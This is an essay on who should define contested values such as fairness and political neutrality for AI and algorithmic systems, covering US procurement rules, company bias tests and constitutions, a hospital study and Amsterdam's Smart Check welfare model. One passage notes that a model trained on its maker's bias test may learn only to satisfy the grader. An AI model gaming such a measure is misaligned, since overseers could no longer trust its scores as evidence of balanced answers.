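Researchers can also leave the judgement to the audience. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Schaul adds that the study sampled 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Measuring perceived slant is reasonable if the aim is trust, but an accurate answer to a factual question may look slanted to people who have the facts wrong.

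### From the order to the contracts

The government's definition changed as officials put it into practice. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies the official guidance in December 2025. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and sets no metric or pass mark. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using prompt pairs. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Since companies' tests measure different things, a vendor could also choose one that its model passes.

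By October 2026, two parts of the government were using different wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause adopted by the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. After criticism from commenters, the agency mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so part of what the clause means in practice can change after both sides have signed. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert from the same month, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy.

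The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a 20 October memo makes compliance with the neutrality principles mandatory. The memo supplies template language that each part of the department can adapt to the context and risk of a purchase. A company that sells the same model to both may therefore have to satisfy two contracts that describe its promises differently.

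### What companies leave to the model

A test covers a few hundred topics, and users ask about many more. For the rest, companies rely on documents that describe how their models should behave. The designer still decides what these documents say, and anyone can read them, but much of what a value means in practice is determined when a model applies them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to describe significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable evidence, and not to present a moral question as balanced when there is no moral ambiguity. The model has to work out which views are significant and which questions are ambiguous. OpenAI's bias test has the same problem, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints. On the question about conquering territory, whether Gemini's answer or everyone else's was better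 depends on which viewpoints count as legitimate.

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, make the best case for "most" viewpoints on request, and use neutral terms "where possible". Anthropic also explains there that by words like "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever they ordinarily mean. It thus deliberately names values without fully defining them, which lets Claude respond to cases Anthropic never considered. But nobody can look up in advance what Claude will count as a lack of consensus, and two versions of the model may judge this differently under the same text.

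Both companies allow some departures from their defaults. Developers who build on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness, as long as they comply with its usage policy. Schaul recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured personalisation in 2023 because "neutral" means different things to different people. Letting users adjust a model allows the value's practical meaning to vary with each user's context, although the company still sets the default and the limits.

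### The case for fiat and the case against

Letting the designer decide saves time. OpenAI needed months to turn its principles into a test, but it did not have to wait for liberals and conservatives to agree on the result, and the test could then run automatically on every new model. A fixed test also applies the same definition of neutrality each time, whereas two citizens' panels could easily define it differently.

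Open fiat also lets outsiders examine the rule and dispute it, which they cannot do when it is hidden in the code. Anthropic published its prompts and its instructions to the grader, and eleven days after releasing the results it corrected one of them, raising the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views from 28 to 35 per cent. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, thinks OpenAI's definition is too narrow. It asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The prompt is a hard case for OpenAI's categories, since naming a party looks like a political opinion and declining looks like a refusal.

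A decision by fiat also gives people somebody to blame, and a contract can make that party pay. The White House order makes vendors pay the costs of removing a model if an agency ends their contract for non-compliance. According to Will, the General Services Administration capped this liability at 25 per cent of the affected order. A vague grounding agreed by hundreds of people would be much harder to enforce against anyone.

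However, the designer often has an interest in the result. OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the prompts, the reference answers and the grader's instructions, and then reported that its newest models did best. It intends the test for training models as well as evaluating them. Once a company trains on a measure, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to satisfy the grader. Anthropic's model came slightly behind two competitors on Anthropic's own test, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely. But Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions and GPT-5 without any, and it acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect the scores.

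Another objection is that a company's mistake affects more people than a small group's. If one association of single parents adopts a bad rule for fairness, its members suffer, and other groups can learn from the mistake. A company's definition of neutrality affects all its users at once, including people in countries whose politics the designers did not consider. Anthropic concedes that its test focuses mainly on American political debate and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

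These advantages belong mostly to open fiat. A hidden choice is just as fast, but outsiders can't examine it, and the people it harms may not know that anyone made a decision they could object to. So the strongest practical case is for designers who decide quickly, publish the rule together with the alternatives they rejected, and test it against examples from the people it affects. (Whether those people then have reason to accept the decision is a further question.)

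### Learning the grounding from doctors

A designer can hand over part of the decision by asking stakeholders to judge cases and having a program find the rule that fits their judgements. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues plan to do this at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona for four principles of medical ethics. The principles are beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) and justice (treating people fairly).

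They began by talking to three doctors. Several months of discussion produced equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but these represented only three people's views. The new design replaces the discussions with questionnaires:

1. Medical staff go through 75 real cases and pick out those in which the principles might conflict. The researchers vary these to create about 150 synthetic cases.
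2. Ten doctors and nurses each predict how the patient's condition would change after a given treatment, for 15 cases each.
3. Each of them then sees 45 other cases, including the predicted changes but not the diagnosis, and judges whether the treatment promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. Every case gets three judgements.
4. A program searches for a formula that fits the answers, separately for each principle.

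The program looks for the formula f with the highest value of

Aff(f) − λ × Comp(f),

where Aff(f) is how well the formula fits the answers, Comp(f) is the number of arithmetical operations in it, and λ is the penalty for each operation. The paper gives the design and no resulting formulas, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method captures what doctors mean.

The method has advantages over fiat because doctors find it easier to judge a case than to define beneficence, and other hospitals could repeat the study and compare their formulas. Still, the designers make several choices before any doctor answers a question, including the value of λ, the penalty for each operation in a formula. Suppose autonomy depends on whether the patient understood the instructions, was informed about the treatments and decided without pressure, each scored 0 or 1. Multiplying all three takes two operations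 and might miss the doctors' answers by 0.18 on average. Using only "informed" takes no operations and might miss by 0.30. If λ is 0.05, the longer formula wins with a score of −0.28 against −0.30. If λ is 0.07, the shorter one wins with −0.30 against −0.32, and putting pressure on a patient no longer affects the autonomy score.

The designers also choose the variables, which for beneficence and non-maleficence include the patient's age and whether the patient has social support. If the participants tend to see less benefit in treating very old patients, the formula may learn to do the same, and fitting it more closely to their answers would not show whether that is right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found no suitable variables for justice, because judging it requires comparing a patient with others. They still ask about justice in the questionnaire, hoping to learn which norms matter.

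Autonomy has a problem much like the reversed ratio on uHelp. The three doctors agreed on three norms: staff must inform patients, respect their wishes about treatment and not coerce them. The variables for the formula are understanding, being informed and freedom from coercion, which leave out respect for the patient's wishes. A formula using only these could not distinguish a surgeon who accepted an informed patient's refusal from one who operated regardless. The printed search rules also let a formula use the participant's own answer as an input. A formula that just repeated that answer would fit perfectly with no operations, but it would be useless for a new case. Both are probably slips that the researchers can easily correct, but fitting the data would not reveal either.

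The choice of participants also matters, and the researchers say it depends on whose perspective they want, which could be one person's, a department's or a whole hospital's. All ten participants are doctors or nurses, and the questionnaire does not go to patients. A patient who had refused an operation might judge her case very differently from the surgeon who recommended it.

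## Who has authority over the grounding

In the hospital study, doctors and nurses define beneficence. A patient could reasonably ask why they get to decide, and the formal models don't address that question. Osman and d'Inverno mention a company, an elected medical board and a vote of app users as possible deciders, but leave the rules for whose view counts to future work. In their notation, a taxonomy of values belongs to a person or a collective. The model treats a hospital's taxonomy the same way whether a board wrote it after months of debate or the director wrote it quickly.

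Other researchers also treat the question as open. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists who should make the decisions as an unsolved challenge, and adds that combining people's values is a normative problem as well as an optimisation problem. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) notes that an organisation might revise its rules to fit its members' values or its owners' values, and that the two can be very different.

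### Five claims to decide

The company that owns a robot has a claim to decide how the robot's values are grounded, because it pays for the robot, is legally liable for it and could have decided not to build it. If customers can easily buy another robot, the company seems as free to choose what helpfulness means for its robot as a newspaper is to choose its editorial line. This claim weakens when the robot's behaviour affects people who did not choose it. If a care home buys the robot, the residents have to live with the company's grounding of privacy, and they cannot reasonably be expected to move out to avoid it.

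Experts can claim to understand the consequences. A surgeon knows better than most patients what an operation will do. But the surgeon can know that it will add two years to a woman's life and take away her speech without knowing whether it will do her good. Expertise can also make other people dependent. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two popular ways of explaining government algorithms to citizens promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. Pamuk proposes explanations that make public scrutiny easier.

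An elected council already settles many disputed questions for the people it governs, who can vote it out if they dislike the results. Its decisions can also bind people who will never agree, such as the two camps in the gun debate. However, elections give voters little control over a grounding. People choose councillors for their views on housing or taxes, and few will ever hear which measure of fairness the welfare office uses. The people that measure affects most may also be too few to influence an election.

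Users know from experience how a rule works, and on uHelp they are the people who have to follow it. But a majority of users can vote for a grounding that suits only themselves. In a community of forty volunteers and fifteen older members, the volunteers could vote to replace the even split of work with balanced give and take, and the older members would lose the help the community was meant to provide. With other systems, such as COMPAS, the users are the wrong people to ask, because the users are judges and the defendants have much more to lose.

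The last group with a claim to authority is everyone the system affects. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* appeals to the all-affected principle, which requires that people significantly affected by a decision have a say in it, directly or through representatives. Someone then has to decide who is affected and how much. A risk score affects both defendants and the people a released defendant might attack. If everyone affected has one vote, defendants are a tiny minority. If votes depend on how much each person has at stake, someone must first weigh months in jail against a small chance of becoming a victim, which is a large part of what the parties disagree about.

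These claims are easier to reconcile if they cover different parts of the decision. Surgeons could predict the results of an operation, patients could judge which results count as good for them, and an elected body could decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree. The elected body would still have much power, but no group would have to be right about everything.

### Standards of legitimacy

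A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it have reason to accept it. This is a different question from whether the decision is correct, and also from whether people do accept it, since they may simply have given up. Five standards are useful for judging how a group chose its grounding:

- *Fair say*: people with a stake in the grounding can influence it, and nobody has much less influence than others without a good reason.
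- *Public reasons*: the people who decide publish the grounding, along with reasons that their opponents can recognise as relevant.
- *Competence*: they understand how the system works and what it does to people.
- *Good results*: the grounding works acceptably in practice.
- *Contest, revise or leave*: people can challenge the grounding and get it changed, or avoid the system at a reasonable cost.

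Wong's own standards come from accountability for reasonableness, a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for deciding which treatments a health system will pay for. Reasonable people disagree about those decisions too, and there isn't enough money to satisfy everyone. The framework requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons, to rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and to allow appeals and revisions. A public regulator must enforce these requirements. Wong adds that a company must explain in plain language what its algorithm does and which groups it will benefit or harm. If the company doesn't, he considers its use of the algorithm illegitimate.

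Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded", so it is unclear which reasons count. Wong favours a stricter test from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which in practice means choosing the option that is least objectionable to its strongest opponents. This test protects vulnerable people from arguments about overall efficiency, but its view of fairness is itself controversial.

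Results alone can't settle legitimacy, because the parties to a grounding conflict measure results differently. ProPublica and Northpointe could each cite figures that supported its position. Results are most useful when a system fails by every party's measure.

The table shows how well the mechanisms discussed so far meet the standards. The entries are judgements about a typical case, and a careful design could improve on most of them.

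| Mechanism | Fair say | Public reasons | Competence | Good results | Contest, revise or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grounding for each context | Good for insiders, poor for outsiders | Good if each context publishes its rule | Good on local matters | Good until one decision binds several contexts | Good if leaving is cheap |
| Aggregation | Good on paper | Poor | Mixed | Good for small differences, poor for opposed camps | Poor |
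| Several agreements | Good within a group, unclear between groups | Mixed | Mixed | Good if groups can act separately | Good if people can change groups |
| Argument and negotiation | Depends on who attends | Good for argument, poor for bargaining | Good if participants hear evidence | Often good, but hard to repeat | Good while talks continue |
| Designer fiat | Poor | Good if open, absent if hidden | Good on technique, weaker on people's lives | Fast, but mistakes spread widely | Depends on the owner |

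Aggregation does poorly on public reasons, even though a city can publish the formula and all the data. Those explain how the city arrived at a number, but they do not give a resident a reason to accept the number as a view of security. In the gun example, the consensus rested on a claim that no resident believed. Aggregation also does poorly on contestation, because a resident who thinks the result is wrong has nobody to persuade. She can change her own answer, which will hardly move the average, or ask whoever chose the formula to choose another.

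Argument is rated cautiously on fair say because that depends heavily on who can attend. An organiser could make participation fairer by choosing participants at random and paying them.

A grounding set by fiat can be easier to revise than a negotiated one. A company that discovers a mistake in its test of political neutrality can correct it the same week, while a community that spent six months negotiating may not want to start again. But the company also decides whether to listen to objections. This matters less for a chatbot, which people can easily replace, than for a city's welfare office.

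### Why no procedure is neutral

Suppose the members of a city agree that they can't agree on what fairness means, and decide to use a fair procedure to choose a grounding. They now need to know which procedures are fair. The argument that follows from this is a regress:

1. People disagree about which grounding of fairness to use, so they need a procedure for choosing one.
2. Every procedure gives some people more influence, or some kinds of disagreement more weight, than another available procedure would.
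3. To prefer one procedure to another as fairer is therefore to rely on a grounding of fairness.
4. If people disagree about that grounding too, they need a further procedure to choose it, and the same problem arises again.

So the city must either go on forever or stop at a procedure that it has not chosen fairly by everyone's lights.

In the survey on adoption by same-sex couples, the choice of p and of country weights changed the sign of the consensus. Choosing the median means counting each country or person as one vote for or against a change, while choosing the midpoint means giving the most weight to whoever disagrees most. Weighting by population treats Europeans as equals, and counting each country once treats nations as equals. Each of these choices reflects a recognisable idea of fairness. Badano's test has the same difficulty, since it resembles the midpoint in giving the most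 protection to whoever objects most strongly.

Putting the meaning of a value to a vote leaves open how much each person's vote should count. Suppose a city of 1,000 people has 100 welfare applicants, and everyone votes on which of two measures of fairness to use for a fraud model. Eighty applicants and 360 other residents support measure X, while 20 applicants and 540 others support measure Y. With one vote each, Y wins by 560 to 440. If the applicants have ten votes each because the model affects them more, X wins by 1,160 to 740. Residents who disagree about how many votes applicants should have are disagreeing about fairness, which is what the vote was meant to settle.

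The choice also begins before anyone votes or runs a formula. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons between options, so a researcher studying people's preferences must select a few to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the researcher has to know that trade-offs between truth and kindness are relevant. That selection already relies on a theory of what values are. A survey about fairness that asks only about error rates would not reveal that respondents object to risk scores altogether.

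The argument shows that no procedure is neutral between all views of fairness, but it doesn't show that all procedures are equally bad. A lottery among the company's shareholders would be a worse way to ground fairness in welfare than a vote of the city, and people on both sides of the dispute about measures could explain why. The fourth step also depends on people disagreeing about procedures as much as they do about groundings, and sometimes they disagree less.

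### Ways to stop the regress

Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could agree on political principles, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought similar ideas to AI in 2020. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), he argues that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The process should not give any party an arbitrary advantage, and people may then be content with the results even if they disagree with the principles.

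Wong replies that such an agreement is necessarily too thin to tell a welfare office which group's interests come first. The objection seems right about the choice of p. A supporter of the median thinks it arbitrary to give extreme opinions extra influence, while a supporter of the midpoint thinks it arbitrary to ignore how far the minority is from the result. Both accept that arbitrary advantages are unfair, but "arbitrary" is another value label without an agreed grounding. The agreement can still exclude some procedures that hardly anyone would defend, such as one that hides the rule from the people it affects, or one that lets a company pick the measure on which its own product scores best.

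Another reply is to give somebody provisional authority and let others appeal. On this view, the regress needs no final answer. The city can use a procedure that some people consider unfair as long as they can reopen the question later with new evidence or arguments. Wong considers revision especially important for algorithms because their use in high-stakes decisions is recent and research is likely to overturn current views about fairness measures.

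Provisional authority works only if an appeal can change the rule and is decided in time. A defendant who wrongly spends a year in jail gains little if the court adopts a better measure afterwards. It also matters who hears the appeal, since a company that judges complaints against its own grounding provides no independent check. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest treating challenges as evidence about the rule itself. One person who breaks or disputes a rule may just be an exception, but a pattern of such cases would indicate that the rule no longer matches people's values. For uHelp, this could mean automatically reopening the definition of fairness after, say, a tenth of members had disputed a blocked request within three months. Somebody would still have to choose that threshold, but disagreements about it would be much smaller than disagreements about fairness.

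Existing law is a third option. A legislature's authority comes from a constitution and elections that predate the dispute, so nobody has to invent a procedure while considering which result it will produce. Wong sees two problems with relying on anti-discrimination law for the meaning of fairness. Algorithms find patterns unrelated to race or sex, so they can discriminate on grounds that no statute covers, and laws change slowly. Laws also often name a value without defining it. For example, a statute that requires equal treatment does not specify whether a programmer should equalise false positive rates or predictive values.

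The law is better at settling who decides than at settling what the grounding is. Combining the law with the right to appeal seems the most promising of these replies. A legislature can name a body to choose the measure, specify whom that body must consult, and set a deadline for it to review the measure. Someone who thinks the constitution itself is unfair can still raise the regress, but the same complaint applies to every other law.

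### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, and tried harder than most cities to make it fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

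The city also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
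| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They decided against equalising the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged because they thought that measure was about the model's efficiency and neglected its effect on vulnerable groups.

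This reasoning is sensible, but the measure they chose differs from the false positive rate in a way that matters to honest applicants. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation,

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that p was 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 14 per cent in both groups, 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have faced an investigation, compared with 35 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. These values of p are unusually high because the training data came from past investigations. With values of 7 and 10 per cent, the false positive rates would differ by only about 3 per cent. The choice of measure may therefore have mattered less in daily use than in the tests, although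 few residents could have worked that out.

To correct the bias, the city gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data. The gap in its chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew, as expected from the fairness theorems. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew as well. The city told the journalists that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Deciding which groups to compare is also part of the grounding, and a parent on the development team might have chosen different groups.

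In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. According to the municipal research platform openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, so Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023.

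### Who was heard in Amsterdam

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, and thought the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. It also called the model disproportionate for using so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but went ahead.

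The council thought the city should not score applicants in this way at all, so most of these objections had little to do with which fairness measure to use. The developers had wanted advice on how to do the scoring fairly. A group can have real influence over a grounding without having any say in the decision that makes it necessary. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the model. He may be right, but this is a weak reason to discount the council's advice, because people who reject a system on principle are also among those it affects.

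The elected city council had little more influence at first. Its members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to launch, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council instead of asking it to vote. Councillors questioned the evaluation in early 2024 and agreed in April to end the project, but Groot Wassink had already stopped it.

Amsterdam did better at giving public reasons. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, explains why the city wanted the model, which data it used and how employees would check its advice. The entry also states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it does not name the measure of equality used. The city published a separate report on bias. It also gave journalists the model, which let them find the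 problem with parents.

The city still needed a grounding after it stopped the model. Applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Nobody had consulted the public on whether the caseworkers' pattern of errors was fair. The old method had the advantage of already being in place, but if legitimacy requires a fair say and public reasons, it should have to meet the same standards as the model.

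Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and gave no sign that Smart Check was a factor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Dutch law requires cities to involve people who receive benefits, so the city created a successor a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the new council's members and must expressly weigh their advice if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks, but does not have to follow it. The council may not advise on individual complaints, although it can use what it learns from them. All its seats were originally for recipients and their representatives, but Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) guarantees them only six of up to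 twelve.

So the law gives recipients a right to be heard but leaves the decision with officials. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tell officials to say from the start how they will use people's input, and to explain decisions that go against it. Leaving the decision with officials is defensible if voters can hold them to account, but consultation then informs officials more than it gives recipients a share of power.

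### Public consultations by AI companies

Companies that make chatbots have consulted the public too. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that a few developers mainly set the values of AI models and that the public has little say. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles that a model learns to follow.

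The participants matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not balance the sample by race, because the survey company did not track it, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicate, irrelevant and unusable statements, leaving 275.

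Huang and colleagues chose among these statements using *group-aware consensus*. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the probability that a member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. This protects minorities. Suppose, for illustration, that one group has 80 per cent of the participants and the other has 20 per cent.

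| Statement | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so the second statement would get in and the more popular first one would not. Scoring statements this way is a reasonable way to prevent a majority from deciding everything, but the participants did not choose the view of fairness behind it. The developers also chose the cut-off. They took 95 distinct ideas from the public, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, to make training more likely to succeed and the two models easier to compare.

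Huang and colleagues openly list such choices so that others can make them differently, and they published the data and the code. But their method selects statements that both groups like, and people tend to like statements that leave the hard cases open. This limitation matters more for groundings than for values in general. One of the resulting principles is that the AI should provide information in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner. Almost everyone can vote for that, including people who would disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion was honest. The model therefore had to supply much of the grounding for the public's value labels.

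Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution, so they could not tell participants how much the model reflected what they had voted for.

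The public model was an experiment. Anthropic continued to write the constitution for its products, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which accurately described the chatbot as Anthropic's.

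OpenAI began by paying others to experiment. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes its plan to fund democratic processes for governing the behaviour of AI. The plan also supported the work on moral graphs. In August 2025 the company published its own consultation, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world judged answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec and found that they mostly agreed. Where they did not, it changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

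Asking people about particular answers gets closer to a grounding than asking them to vote on principles. The two exercises were otherwise alike, in that each company chose the participants, the questions and the method of analysis, and decided what to do with the result. On the five standards, both exercises improved public reasons and gave the companies better information about people's views. Neither gave the public power to overrule a company, and users outside the sample had no more say than before.

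A company could go further without giving up control of its product. It could promise to adopt any change that passes a published threshold unless it gives a reason for refusing, and let an outside body judge whether the reason is adequate. The company would lose some freedom to act quickly, but people could see whether their participation had made a difference.

### Do people accept a grounding they opposed?

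Consultations are partly meant to help the losing side accept the result. Most participants in the moral graph study were willing to call the result fair even if it did not favour their own value, but they had nothing at stake, such as welfare payments or a jail sentence.

In 2019 the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues published a large set of experiments, some with invented decisions and some in the field, on why people accept political decisions. People were more willing to accept a result when they considered the procedure fair, but whether they got the outcome they wanted mattered far more. If the same is true of groundings, a vote on the meaning of fairness will win over some opponents, but many others will go on objecting.

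The experiments concerned policies, and people may react differently to losing a vote on a grounding. Someone outvoted on what "fair" means has to use a system that calls something fair when she thinks it isn't, whereas someone outvoted on a tax can easily say that she lost. She may resent the use of the word more than the rule itself. Or she may care less than she would about a policy, because a definition seems remote until it affects her.

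uHelp would be a good place to find out. Researchers could ask the members of many new communities which grounding of fairness they prefer, and then assign the communities at random to a rule set by the designer, a vote or a discussion followed by a vote. To separate the effect of the procedure from that of the outcome, they would compare only members who had ended up with a grounding they opposed. They could then record who followed the rule, who challenged it and who left over the next six months. Behaviour would be better evidence than a questionnaire on the day of the vote, when nobody has yet had a request refused.

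High acceptance would not prove that a procedure was legitimate. Older members who depend on the app might comply with an unfair rule because they have nowhere else to ask for help. Researchers would also need to ask people why they complied and whether they knew how to get the rule changed.
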